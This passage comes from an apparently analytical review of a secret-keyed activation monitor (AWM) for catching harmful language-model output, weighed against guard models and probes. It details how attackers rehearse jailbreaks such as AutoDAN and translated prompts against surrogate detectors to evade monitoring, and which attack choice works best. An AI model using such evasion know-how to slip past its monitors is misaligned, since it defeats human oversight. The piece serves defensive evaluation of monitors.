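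The cosine between two probes can also be misleading. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones in several subject areas, and tested how well a probe from one area worked in another. They compared two probes' weights, w_A and w_B, with a version of the cosine that takes account of how the activations vary:

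cos_Σ(A, B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each activation value varies and which values vary together. When the activations are measured relative to their average, this quantity is the correlation between the two probes' raw scores. It predicted a probe's performance in a new area with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

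For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Probe A has the weights (1, 2) and probe B has the weights (1, −2). The correlation between their scores is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4), or about 0.92, because almost all the variation in the scores comes from the first number, which both probes weight in the same way. The ordinary cosine between their weights is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, which wrongly suggests that their scores would tend to move in opposite directions. Real activations are similarly uneven. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Ying and colleagues used, the activations had 8,192 numbers but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. An attacker's probe could therefore have quite different weights from the provider's and still give similar scores.

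Ying and colleagues also found several mutually orthogonal directions that could each distinguish true from false statements across all the areas tested. If harmful content also has several such directions, retraining might not always recover the same one. A provider could then choose one at random and keep the choice secret, but this would be a weak key if there were only a handful, since an attacker could reproduce and test them all.

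### A surrogate with a different key

AWM can use far more directions because the provider trains the model to use whichever one the key generates. An attacker who knows the method can fine-tune the same base model on the same public data with his own key. He gets a working detector, but its direction is almost certainly nearly orthogonal to the provider's. Compute is not the obstacle, since Aremu and colleagues report that one complete experimental run, including fine-tuning and preparing adaptive attacks, took about 18 hours on a single graphics card.

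Detectors with nearly orthogonal keys can still make correlated mistakes. Both detectors learn from the same labels and should flag mostly the same responses, so their scores will be correlated across ordinary traffic even if the directions are orthogonal. The key can protect the provider only to the extent that misses depend on the direction. For example, fine-tuning may link translated answers more strongly to one direction than to another, or the activations of a particular response may happen to point partly towards one key and away from another. We cannot predict from the geometry alone how many misses are of this kind.

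In a test by Aremu and colleagues, an attacker prepared prompts with a surrogate and then sent the same prompts to the deployed system. They describe two kinds of adaptive attacker. The first tries a collection of known jailbreaks on his surrogate and keeps those that produce a harmful response without an alert. The second uses an automated search to find prompts that do the same. Both finish preparing before they contact the deployed system. The table shows the share of harmful responses that escaped each monitor when its threshold was set at a false-positive rate of 1%.

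| Deployed monitor | Attacker's surrogate | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | The same public guard model | 0.85 |
| QwenGuard | The same public guard model | 0.79 |
| Probe without a key | A probe from the same procedure, with no key to set it apart | 0.93 |
| AWM | An AWM detector with a different key | 0.37 ± 0.11 |

Out of 100 harmful responses from such an attacker, the provider would detect about 63 with AWM, 21 with QwenGuard, 15 with LlamaGuard and 7 with the probe. Even at an evasion rate of 0.48, the upper end of its stated range, AWM did much better than the others. The difference matters more if the attacker needs several harmful responses. If each response escaped independently, three in a row would all escape about 5% of the time with AWM and 80% of the time with the unkeyed probe. An attacker who reuses a successful disguise will probably succeed against AWM more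 than 5% of the time, because the outcomes will be correlated.

Like AWM, the probe reads activations, but it had the highest evasion rate, so reading activations instead of text did not protect it from rehearsal. However, comparing the probe with AWM does not isolate the effect of the key, because AWM also fine-tunes the model, which might make its detector harder to evade. Isolating that effect requires comparing AWM with itself and changing only the key that the attacker uses.

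### Moving attacks from one key to another

Aremu and colleagues made this comparison by building AWM detectors with several keys and testing each on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. For each key, they collected the prompts that evaded its detector and produced a response that a GPT model judged harmful. They then tested those prompts against the detectors with other keys. The resulting matrix shows, for each pair of keys, how often prompts selected with one key evaded the detector with the other.

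When the two keys were the same, the evasion rate was 1.00 by construction, because the researchers had kept only the prompts that evaded that detector. This case represents an attacker who has obtained the key and can test attacks on the real detector. When the keys differed, the rate fell to between 0.24 and 0.59, so changing only the key stopped between 41% and 76% of the selected attacks from working.

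Some of the spread is probably noise. With 200 responses, an evasion rate of 0.40 would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The actual margins must be wider, because each entry includes only prompts that had already produced harm and evaded one detector. With 50 such prompts, the margin would be about 14 points. But the gap between the lowest and highest entries is 35 points, and some pairs of keys may really share more misses than others. A provider that draws one key at random would not know how many misses it shares with other keys unless it tested this before deploying the model, by attacking its own detector with surrogates built from many other keys.

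The entries for different keys do not show how much the surrogate helped the attacker, because AWM also misses a substantial share of harmful responses from jailbreaks that nobody has tested against any monitor. If the detector would have missed 35% of the harmful responses in this test anyway, a transfer rate of 0.37 would mean that the surrogate was almost useless. If it would have missed only 10%, the surrogate would have nearly quadrupled the attacker's chance of evasion. Distinguishing these cases requires the evasion rate of the same prompts before selection, measured with the same key.

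Aremu and colleagues attribute the remaining transfer to responses that produce a weak watermark whatever the key. These may include harmful responses that are short or written as stories, which the detector sometimes missed. The explanation is plausible, but the matrix does not prove it. Alternatively, some prompts may reliably lead the model to give borderline answers, which the GPT judge labelled harmful but most detectors scored just below their thresholds. In that case, better labels might reduce the transfer, but changing the key would not.

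### Rehearsing against four keys

If some responses evade the detector whatever its key, an attacker can look for them by building several surrogates and keeping only the prompts that evade all of them. Aremu and colleagues tried this with four surrogates, each with a different key. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 evaded all four, and 6 of those 16 also evaded a detector with a fifth key.

Six of the 16 prompts succeeded (37.5%), almost exactly the evasion rate with a single surrogate, so the test shows no benefit from the three extra surrogates. But 16 prompts are too few to rule one out. The 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 61%, so the true rate could be half the observed one, or high enough that most of the selected prompts would succeed. Extra surrogates should help if some responses are hard to detect with any key, because each surrogate removes more of the prompts that depend on luck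 with a particular key and so raises the proportion that would work with any key. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points on either side would require roughly 90 prompts that pass all four surrogates, which at the same pass rate means starting with between 5,000 and 6,000 candidates.

The low pass rate is a smaller obstacle than it looks because the attacker discards most candidates offline. Only 6 of the original 1,000 candidates (0.6%) got through every stage, but the attacker discards 984 candidates before sending any. The success rate that matters to the provider is therefore 6 in 16. The other 10 would have raised an alert and given the provider an example of the attack.

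*The Model's Tell* (2026) reports a related test without keys. Its detectors look for signs that a model is leaking its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives it. The attacker had full knowledge of one detector, a probe, and prepared attacks to evade it. Recall fell to 8.0% when the operator used only that probe. With a second probe added, recall was 97.6% when the attacker had not prepared for the new probe and 75.5% when the attacker had prepared for both.

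A second detector unfamiliar to the attacker therefore made a large difference there too, and much of its benefit remained even when the attacker knew about it. The percentages are not comparable with those for AWM because the task and the detectors are different. The second probe was also fixed, and it protected the operator best while the attacker was unaware of it or could not copy it. *The Model's Tell* cautions that the experiment does not establish robustness against attackers who can adapt repeatedly.

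### A surrogate built on another model

In the tests so far, the attacker knew which base model the provider had started from. Aremu and colleagues also tested an attacker who works with a different one. They prepared adaptive attacks on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a public model, and sent the finished prompts unchanged to their watermarked Qwen2.5-7B. To succeed, the prompts had to produce harmful responses from a different model, and those responses had to evade a detector that the attacker had never used.

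Only a test with actual prompts can show whether attacks transfer between detectors in different models. Comparing the detectors' directions is not enough. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) trained probes on the responses of Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 models and found that the absolute cosine between any two was below 0.02, although each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on material like its training data. These low cosines are weaker evidence of protection than they seem, because the thousandth number in one model's activations has no particular connection with the thousandth in those of a separately trained model. Two probes could therefore flag exactly the same texts and still have a cosine near zero.

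This test's results are percentages of all attempts, unlike the evasion rates above. Without a monitor, 11.6% to 31.7% of attempts produced a harmful response, depending on the type of jailbreak. With AWM, 0.24% to 13.2% produced a harmful response that escaped detection. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an estimate of the evasion rate among harmful responses.

| Jailbreaks | Harmful, no monitor | Harmful and undetected, AWM | Estimated evasion rate |
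|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | about 19% | 4.6% | about 24% |
| DeepInception | 11.6% | 0.24% | about 2% |
| Multilingual | about 24% | 13.2% | about 55% |
| AutoDAN | 31.7% | 0.50% | about 2% |

Almost no harmful responses evaded detection with DeepInception and AutoDAN. With translated requests, apparently more than half did, which is near the top of the range in the cross-key matrix. Not knowing the base model thus seriously hindered some attacks but hardly affected others. Multilingual also had the lowest AUROC, at 0.90 compared with 0.93 to 0.95 for the other three, but this difference is much smaller than the difference in evasion.

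The estimated evasion rates assume that fine-tuning did not change how often the model complies with these prompts, which the experiment did not check. The figures without a monitor come from the original Qwen model, while those with AWM come from the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning made the model less likely to comply, some of the improvement came from fewer harmful responses rather than better detection, and the true evasion rates would be higher than the estimates. For example, if the fine-tuned model had given a harmful response to only 3% of the DeepInception prompts, the 0.24% that escaped detection would be an evasion rate of 8%.

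AWM is designed to keep the model's answers the same, so a large change in compliance would be surprising, but small changes in a model can affect whether a particular jailbreak works. For Multilingual, 13.2% of attempts produced harmful responses that the detector missed, so the fine-tuned model complied at least 55% as often as the original. For DeepInception and AutoDAN, the corresponding lower bounds are too low to rule out even a very large drop in compliance. Running the fine-tuned model with its detector switched off would measure its compliance directly, because all its harmful responses would be counted.

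Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that their case for AWM is empirical and that a better adaptive attack than those they tried could lower its detection rate. They revised their paper in July 2026, and as of early October no other group appears to have replicated any of their tests or published a stronger one since.

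## The price: ordinary jailbreaks, false alarms and model quality

Many people who misuse a language model copy a jailbreak from the internet or just ask for what they want, without building a surrogate detector. A monitor that stops attacks developed against a surrogate still has to catch these simpler attempts. AWM also has drawbacks that an ordinary probe avoids, because the provider has to fine-tune the model that its customers use.

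### Jailbreaks prepared without a monitor

Aremu and colleagues compared LlamaGuard, QwenGuard, a probe without a key and AWM on the same four families of non-adaptive jailbreaks. Each cell in the table gives the evasion rate at a 1% false-positive rate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Jailbreaks | LlamaGuard | QwenGuard | Probe without a key | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 0.64 (0.72) | 0.61 (0.93) | 0.33 (0.97) | 0.46 (0.93) |
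| DeepInception | 0.85 (0.82) | 0.77 (0.87) | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.67 (0.92) |
| Multilingual | 0.66 (0.44) | 0.39 (0.92) | 0.62 (0.95) | 0.34 (0.96) |
| AutoDAN | 0.90 (0.41) | 0.88 (0.79) | 0.75 (0.87) | 0.68 (0.90) |

AWM had the lowest evasion rate on three jailbreak families. On Jailbroken, it missed 46% of harmful responses, while the probe missed 33%. The probe is the most useful comparison because it was trained on the same data as AWM and reads the same layers. Compared with the probe, the key and its fine-tuning together raised the evasion rate by 13 points on Jailbroken and lowered it by 28 points on Multilingual.

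Unsurprisingly, a plain probe can outperform AWM. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, found simple probes competitive with strong text classifiers, including at low false-positive rates. AWM has the harder task because what the model learns about a random direction must generalise to kinds of harmful text not in the training data.

The test sets seem to have been small. Aremu and colleagues give the evasion rates of AWM and the two guard models to four decimal places, and these rates all match whole numbers of responses if the sets contained 98 Jailbroken, 94 DeepInception, 41 Multilingual and 168 AutoDAN responses. If so, AWM missed 14 Multilingual responses and QwenGuard missed 16. On DeepInception, AWM missed nine fewer than QwenGuard. The probe's rates do not match whole numbers in these sets, which suggests that the researchers tested it on other responses or averaged several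 runs. Its 13-point win on Jailbroken could also be partly luck. AWM had a small advantage throughout because the researchers had chosen its settings on these four families.

LlamaGuard's AUROC fell below 0.5 on Multilingual and AutoDAN, which is worse than guessing.

The March 2026 version of the paper also gives results for BeaverTails, the source of AWM's training data, with no jailbreak applied. The original model answered 64% of these prompts harmfully. The monitors' figures appear to be shares of all prompts, so dividing them by 0.64 gives estimated evasion rates of 0.31 for QwenGuard, 0.43 for the probe, 0.51 for LlamaGuard and 0.52 for AWM. AWM therefore did no better on plain harmful requests than LlamaGuard, the weakest of the other three, even though AWM's AUROC of 0.88 was the highest of the four.

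### How a good AUROC can go with many misses

AWM's AUROC on DeepInception was 0.92, yet it missed 67% of the harmful responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Both figures can be true because AUROC measures how often a harmful response outscores a randomly chosen harmless one, which usually has a middling score. To be caught at a 1% false-positive rate, a harmful response must outscore 99% of the harmless ones, including most of the few that look suspicious.

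Suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful responses follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages lie d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and evasion rate at 1% FPR = Φ(2.33 − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The number 2.33 appears because 1% of harmless scores lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If d is 2, the AUROC is 0.92. But the threshold is then a third of a standard deviation above the average harmful response, and 63% of harmful responses fall below it. The measured figures for AWM on DeepInception and AutoDAN are close to what these formulas predict, so there is nothing peculiar about them.

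Accepting a false-positive rate of 5% would cut the evasion rate in this example from 63% to 36%. To cut it to 10% while keeping false positives at 1%, d would have to be about 3.6, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.995 rather than 0.92. Monitors with high AUROCs can therefore have very different evasion rates when few false positives are allowed.

Real scores do not follow the formulas exactly, and a monitor with a higher AUROC can perform worse at the threshold in use. On Multilingual, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95 but missed 62% of harmful responses, while QwenGuard had an AUROC of 0.92 and missed 39%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers who propose a defence that rejects inputs to publish its full ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. A provider can then read off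 the rates at the threshold it intends to use.

### The attacker's best choice

Averages over families of jailbreaks overstate how well a monitor protects a model, because an attacker does not choose among the families at random. He can find out which one works best without querying the deployed detector. Tests on an AWM detector with any key will probably show that AutoDAN evades it more often than Multilingual does.

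The fair summary for each monitor is therefore its highest evasion rate across all the attacks that Aremu and colleagues reported, rehearsed or not. This is 0.68 for AWM, 0.88 for QwenGuard and 0.90 for LlamaGuard, all with non-adaptive AutoDAN, and 0.93 for the probe, in the surrogate test. AWM is still the best of the four, but its highest rate is only about 22% below QwenGuard's. In the surrogate test alone, its rate was 53% below that of the next best monitor (0.37 against 0.79). An attacker who knew these results would skip the surrogate when facing AWM, use non-adaptive AutoDAN, and escape detection about two times in three.

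Even the highest evasion rate among the attacks tested may understate the monitor's weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, recommends taking the best attack for each image and then averaging, instead of averaging each attack over all the images and reporting the best. Suppose two disguises each evade a monitor on half of all harmful requests, but on opposite halves. Each disguise has an evasion rate of 50%, but the rate is 100% when the better disguise is counted for each request.

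An attacker can exploit this only if he knows which disguise suits which request. He can check this directly if he has a copy of a fixed detector, but against AWM he has to infer it from a surrogate with another key. His success rate should therefore fall between that of the best single family and that of the best choice for each request. If AWM's misses in the four families were independent of each other, at least one disguise would work for 96% of requests. The misses are surely correlated, so the true share is lower, but Aremu and colleagues did not report results for each request.

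### A rehearsed attack that does worse than an unrehearsed one

An attacker with a surrogate can ignore it and use any attack available to an attacker without one. The best adaptive attack must therefore evade a monitor at least as often as the best non-adaptive attack. If a test shows the reverse, the testers have probably not found the best adaptive attack. In their checklist for evaluators, Carlini and colleagues recommend verifying that adaptive attacks do better than any others and making the comparison on each example separately.

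AWM fails this check because rehearsed attacks evade it at a rate of 0.37, compared with 0.68 for AutoDAN. Even the upper end of the stated range for rehearsed attacks, 0.48, is below the unweighted average of AWM's four non-adaptive results, 0.54.

The guard models also fail it, by a smaller margin. Their failure is more surprising, because their attacker practised on an exact copy, and keeping only the attacks that the copy missed should have brought the evasion rate close to 1. Randomness in the model's answers explains some of the shortfall. The rest suggests that the attacks in the surrogate test were weak in general. If so, stronger attacks would raise the evasion rates for both the guard models and AWM, and the test is better evidence of how the monitors compare than of how often any of them would fail against a capable attacker.

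Experience with earlier defences supports this caution. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published methods for protecting classifiers against inputs altered to fool them. The designers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues got past every one using only well-known tools. Designers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without tailoring it to the new one. The attackers in Aremu and colleagues' surrogate test likewise start from known jailbreaks or an automated search and use the surrogate to select among the results. The thirteen defences claimed to withstand an attacker who sees everything, and AWM does not make this claim, so their failure does not predict that AWM will fail, but it does show how easily designers underestimate attacks on their own work.

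Another possible explanation is that the two tests, which both express evasion as a share of harmful responses, used responses that aren't comparable. The mix of jailbreaks may have differed, for example. AWM missed 34% of Multilingual responses without any rehearsal, so a rate of 0.37 would be unremarkable if nearly all the prompts that got past the surrogates were translated. But this mix is unlikely, because rehearsal should favour the families that AWM detects least well.

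The choice of model may also inflate AWM's evasion count. According to the March version, the researchers kept the prompts that drew a harmful response from the original model, then counted how often each monitor failed to raise an alert. But AWM runs on the fine-tuned model. If that model refused one of these prompts, AWM would be right not to raise an alert, yet the count would still record an evasion. The surrogate test avoids this problem because it counts only harmful responses.

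The mismatch could explain the whole difference only if fine-tuning had roughly halved the number of harmful answers. Suppose the researchers kept 100 AutoDAN prompts and the fine-tuned model answered 49 of them harmlessly. If AWM missed 37% of the other 51, or 19 responses, the total would be 49 + 19 = 68 evasions, which is the published rate. AWM's training is meant to leave the model's answers unchanged, but AutoDAN tunes the wording of its prompts to one particular model, and small changes to that model could make them fail. Some reduction is therefore plausible, and AWM's true evasion rate on AutoDAN may be somewhat below 0.68.

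### Two versions of the same results

The March 2026 version of the paper and the July revision report the same non-adaptive evasion rates, but the March version describes them as results "under adaptive jailbreak attacks". It also cites the guard models' failures on these attacks as evidence that monitors need secret randomisation. The attacks are non-adaptive under the July version's definition, so the rates measure how well each monitor handles ordinary jailbreaks. Quoting them from the March version as evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks misreads them.

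The March version also gives two sets of AUROC figures for the same watermarked 7B model. AWM scores 0.923 on DeepInception and 0.905 on AutoDAN in the comparison with the guard models, but 0.908 and 0.887 in the comparison with the 14B model. These differences, both under 0.02, could come from generating the responses a second time, and they don't change any of the rankings.

The March version contains a larger discrepancy in AWM's detection rates. Its passage on calibration gives a true-positive rate of 0.211 on DeepInception at a false-positive rate of 1%, but its table of evasion rates implies 0.33 (1 − 0.67). For Multilingual, the passage gives 0.738 and the table implies 0.66. Because the passage's rate is lower than the table's for DeepInception but higher for Multilingual, a stricter threshold in one place cannot alone explain both differences. The passage and the table might be based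 on different sets of responses.

The DeepInception figure would change AWM's worst case. A true-positive rate of 0.211 means an evasion rate of 0.79, which is higher than the 0.68 for AutoDAN and only about 10% below QwenGuard's 0.88. Depending on which reading is correct, AWM's worst-case evasion rate could be anywhere from about 10% to a little over 20% lower than QwenGuard's.

### Who decides what is harmful

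All these rates depend on labels, most of which came from a GPT model that judged whether each response was harmful. The model was instructed to count a response as harmful only if it gave real, usable help, and to treat refusals, warnings, general education and vague or incomplete answers as safe. This is a sensible standard for a provider that cares about consequences, but many jailbreaks produce borderline answers that another judge might label differently.

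The judge's errors can raise or lower the measured evasion rate, depending on whether it labels harmless responses harmful or overlooks harmful ones. Suppose it labels 100 responses harmful, but ten are harmless and the monitor correctly ignores all ten. If the monitor also misses 36 of the 90 harmful ones, the measured evasion rate is 46%, but the true rate is 40%. Now suppose all 100 labels are correct and the monitor misses 46 of those responses, but the judge has overlooked another 20 harmful responses that the monitor also missed. The measured rate is again 46%, but the true rate is 66 out of 120, or 55%.

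For AWM, the greater danger is that the GPT judge overlooks harm. If the judge misses the same kinds of harm as Qwen3Guard-Stream, which marked the onsets in AWM's training data, the test leaves out the responses that AWM is most likely to miss. A guard model built to a broader policy, by contrast, may flag a lecture on a dangerous subject that the judge labels safe. Each such flag counts as a false alarm and forces a higher threshold, which makes the guard model miss more of what it was built to catch.

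Labelling errors among the harmless responses matter a great deal at a strict threshold. With 1,000 held-out harmless responses and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the provider sets the threshold so that ten of them exceed it. If five of those ten are harmful responses with the wrong label, only five are real false alarms. The threshold is then higher than it needs to be, and the monitor misses harmful responses that it could have caught while staying within the 1% target. Mislabelling 0.5% of the harmless set in this way would hardly affect the AUROC.

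Having people label a sample of responses, especially those near the threshold, would show how serious these errors are. Aremu and colleagues did not report doing this.

### False alarms among a million responses

An evasion rate describes only harmful responses, but most of the responses that staff review after an alert are harmless. Suppose a service produces a million responses, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 54%, which is AWM's result on Jailbroken.

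| | Responses | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 54 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 10,000 |

Only about one alert in 186 is genuine. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take a person more than 800 hours. The proportion of genuine alerts depends heavily on how common harmful responses are. If 1,000 of the million responses were harmful, the monitor would find 540 of them, and about one alert in 19 would be genuine.

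The provider can raise the threshold, but will lose most true alerts if the scores overlap as much as AWM's do. In the example with two normal distributions two standard deviations apart, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alerts, but the monitor finds only about four of the 100 harmful responses. Detectors did much better at this false-positive rate in another of Aremu and colleagues' tests, but they were looking for data about invented people with distinctive names.

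A second stage is usually a better solution, as in Anthropic's system, where a text classifier checks the responses the probe flags. If the second stage caught 80% of the harmful responses it received and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the 10,000 alerts in the example would shrink to about 100 false ones and 43 true ones, few enough for reviewers to handle.

For a keyed monitor, though, the second stage can undo the benefit of the key, because an attacker needs to evade only one of the two stages. If the second stage is a public guard model, the attacker can test attacks on a copy of it beforehand, and it may then catch very few of them. At LlamaGuard's evasion rate of 0.85 in the surrogate test, the second stage would confirm only about eight of the 54 true alerts. Human reviewers, or a second classifier that outsiders cannot copy, would be a better choice.

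Counting alerts by account also helps, because someone who systematically misuses a model will often get several harmful responses. A single alert is poor grounds for acting against a customer. If false alarms were independent, an honest user who received 100 responses a month would have a 63% chance of at least one. In practice, false alarms cluster on people such as security researchers and novelists, whose legitimate work resembles misuse, so a rule that acts on repeated alerts would affect them most. It would also miss an attacker who needs only one answer.

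Aremu and colleagues mention in their impact statement that a provider could also use hidden detectors to enforce policies that its users might contest. Users would have no chance to dispute an alert they did not know about.

### What fine-tuning does to the model

Almost all customers of a language model are harmless and gain nothing directly from the watermark, so even a small loss of quality affects far more people than the attacks do. Carlini and colleagues argue that, for defences in general, any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be unacceptable when attacks are rare and errors on them do little harm.

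The March version compares the original 7B model with one watermarked version on six public benchmarks. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | Watermarked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 53.8 | 54.8 | +1.0 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 60.0 | 58.0 | −2.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 42.8 | 44.2 | +1.4 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common falsehoods | 64.8 | 64.2 | −0.6 |
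| GSM8K | school mathematics | 84.2 | 77.1 | −7.1 |
| MATH-Hard | competition mathematics | 22.4 | 19.8 | −2.6 |

Four of the six changes are two points or less, and two of those four are gains, as we would expect if the watermark made little difference to these skills. The decline was larger in mathematics, where the share of wrong answers on GSM8K rose from 15.8% to 22.9%, nearly one and a half times as many.

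Aremu and colleagues suggest that small disturbances to the activations can cause errors in calculations with many steps. If a typical problem takes ten steps and one wrong step spoils the answer, a score of 84.2% corresponds to an error rate of 1.7% per step, and a score of 77.1% to 2.6%. This increase of less than one percentage point per step is enough to produce the whole loss, but it might go unnoticed on a benchmark that needs only one or two steps. The researchers did not test this explanation, for example by comparing short problems with long ones.

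The July version reports a much smaller loss on GSM8K, 1.7 points over ten random seeds, and describes the drop across seven benchmarks as small. If the original model's score was the same as before, the fine-tuned model makes about one extra mistake for every nine the original made. The choice of test questions cannot explain the difference between the versions, because GSM8K has about 1,300 questions and chance alone would rarely shift the gap between two models by more than three points. The particular fine-tuned model or the way the researchers scored it must have been different in March.

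Ten seeds give better evidence of the typical loss than a single run, so 1.7 points is the figure to use. But a provider deploys one fine-tuned model and also needs to know how much individual runs vary. If a seven-point loss is within the normal range, the provider should benchmark each new model before release and discard the bad ones. On the 14B model, the March version tested only IFEval, where the score fell by half a point. Nobody has published the effect on mathematics at that size.

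Public benchmarks also leave out much of what customers use commercial models for, such as long documents, programs and conversations. Most benchmark answers are short and easy to score. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have effects that appear only when millions of people use the model.

### Computing costs

Once the model is trained, AWM adds almost no computation or memory use to running it. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is about 15 billion for Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing one activation of 3,584 numbers with one key direction takes about 14,000 operations, or a millionth of the model's total per token. Using a separate direction for each of 20 policies takes about 150,000 operations, or a hundred-thousandth of that total. The 20 directions fit into about 140 kilobytes of memory.

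Running an 8B guard model alongside a 7B main model at least doubles the computation and takes about 16 gigabytes of extra memory. The user's wait grows by a smaller proportion, because the guard model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, while the main model has to generate them one by one. If the main model is much larger, a guard model of this size adds proportionally much less computation and memory.

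AWM has no such advantage over an ordinary probe, because both compare activations with a stored direction. The probe also leaves the model untouched, so a hosting company can add one to a public model it already serves and replace it in minutes. With AWM, the company has to serve its own altered copy of the model and repeat the quality checks whenever it changes the key.

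## What a secret key can guarantee for a classifier

The value of a detector's secret key depends on how much the detector's errors change from key to key. With a cipher, the designers can state what an attacker must do to read a message without the key, which is usually to solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be infeasible. If the key has 128 random bits, an attacker who tries every key faces about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and each extra bit doubles the work. But he can evade a detector without finding its key, because he needs only one harmful response that the detector fails to flag. If the same response escapes under every key, a family of 10³⁸ detectors protects the provider no better than a single public one.

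### The choice of key as a game

Suppose the provider draws a key at random and keeps it secret. The attacker knows how the provider draws keys but not which one came up, and he picks a harmful response x. He wins if the deployed detector misses it. His chance of winning with x is

m(x) = the share of keys whose detectors miss x

and his best possible chance, the value of the game, is

V = the largest m(x) among all harmful responses he can obtain

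The ordinary evasion rate, averaged over keys, is the average of m(x) over some set of harmful responses, so V can be much higher. In practice the attacker picks a prompt and the model's answer varies, which adds a second source of randomness to m(x) but doesn't change the argument.

Take three equally likely keys, A, B and C, and ten harmful responses. The table shows three ways in which the detectors might err.

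| | A misses | B misses | C misses | Evasion rate under each key | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate misses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10% | 1/3 |
| Separate misses and a shared one | 1 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 20% | 1 |
| Only a shared miss | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10% | 1 |

An attacker who knows the key always evades detection in all three cases. If no two detectors miss the same response, keeping the key secret cuts the attacker's chance to one in three, and with n keys it would be one in n. If all the detectors miss response 4, the attacker can send that response without knowing the key. The evasion rate for a single detector is 10% in both the top and bottom rows, so a provider that tests only one detector cannot distinguish them.

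Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) analysed this game for classifiers in general in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. They defined the matching penny gap as the share of classifiers an attacker could fool by choosing a separate input for each, minus the largest share he can fool with a single input. The name comes from a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the example, the gap is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 when the misses are separate and zero when the miss is shared. They proved that, under attack, the error rate of a randomly drawn classifier equals the average error rate of the individual classifiers minus the average gap. A random draw therefore never does worse than the average member of the family, but it beats the best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the average error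 rate and the best member's.

Two of their examples show the extremes of how much randomisation can help. In one, infinitely many straight boundaries surround a data point, all at the same distance but in different directions. The attacker can move the point across any one of them, but no single move crosses two. Choosing the boundary at random therefore reduces the attacker's chance of success from certainty to zero. In the other, the boundaries lie one inside another. If the attacker can fool two of these classifiers separately, he can also fool both with the same input, so choosing between them at random doesn't help.

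If a provider published a probe's direction and kept only the threshold secret, it would be in the contour-line case, because any harmful response that scored below the lowest possible threshold would evade detection whichever threshold was in use. AWM's nearly orthogonal key directions look more like the straight boundaries, although its detectors can still miss the same responses.

### How many misses the keys share

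Aremu and colleagues did not estimate V, but their test with four surrogates gives some indication of how many misses the keys share. A simple model helps to interpret it. Suppose that a share s of harmful responses escapes under every key, and that each of the others escapes any given key with probability q, independently from key to key. The share that escapes n keys is then

P(n) = s + (1 − s)qⁿ

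and a response that has escaped n keys escapes one more with probability P(n + 1)/P(n).

The average evasion rate across different keys was 0.37. If there are no shared misses, q is 0.37, so 0.37⁴, or 1.9%, of responses escape four keys, and 37% of those escape a fifth. If 20% of responses are shared misses, q has to fall to about 0.21 to keep the rate for a single key at 37%. Then 20% of responses escape four keys, nearly all of them shared misses, and 99% of those escape a fifth.

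| | Escape four keys | Of those, escape a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No shared misses | 1.9% | 37% |
| One shared miss per 1,000 responses | 2.0% | 40% |
| 200 shared misses per 1,000 responses | 20% | 99% |
| Observed | 1.6% (16 of 1,000) | 37.5% (6 of 16) |

The observed figures fit the top row closely. Aremu and colleagues note the match with 0.37⁴ but caution that evasions of different keys need not be independent. The match is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the remaining transfer, that some responses produce a weak watermark whatever the key. If the watermark in those responses was weak enough to escape every key, they would make up most of the 16 survivors, and nearly all 16 should have escaped the fifth detector, but it caught ten of them.

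The test rules out shared misses as common as in the 20% case. The 37% rate comes from prompts that had already evaded one surrogate, and shared misses are more common in that group than among all harmful responses. If they made up 20% of that group, they would make up only about 5% of all harmful responses. If the 1,000 candidates had not been preselected, the model would therefore predict that about 5% of them escape four keys. Its prediction for the fifth key would hardly change, at 97%, which is incompatible with 6 successes out of 16. The fifth-key figure is also more reliable than the four-key figure, because candidates had to be both harmful and undetected to pass the four-key filter, and the published figures do not separate the two requirements.

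However, sixteen cases cannot rule out rarer shared misses, and even rare ones would ruin the guarantee. With one shared miss per 1,000 responses, the fifth-key rate would be 40% instead of 37%, a difference that would take thousands of survivors to detect. Under the same model, 97% of the responses that escape ten keys would also escape an eleventh, because nearly all of them would be shared misses. In the test, six responses escaped all five keys. With no shared misses, about seven would be expected to do so by chance, but some of the six may still escape every key.

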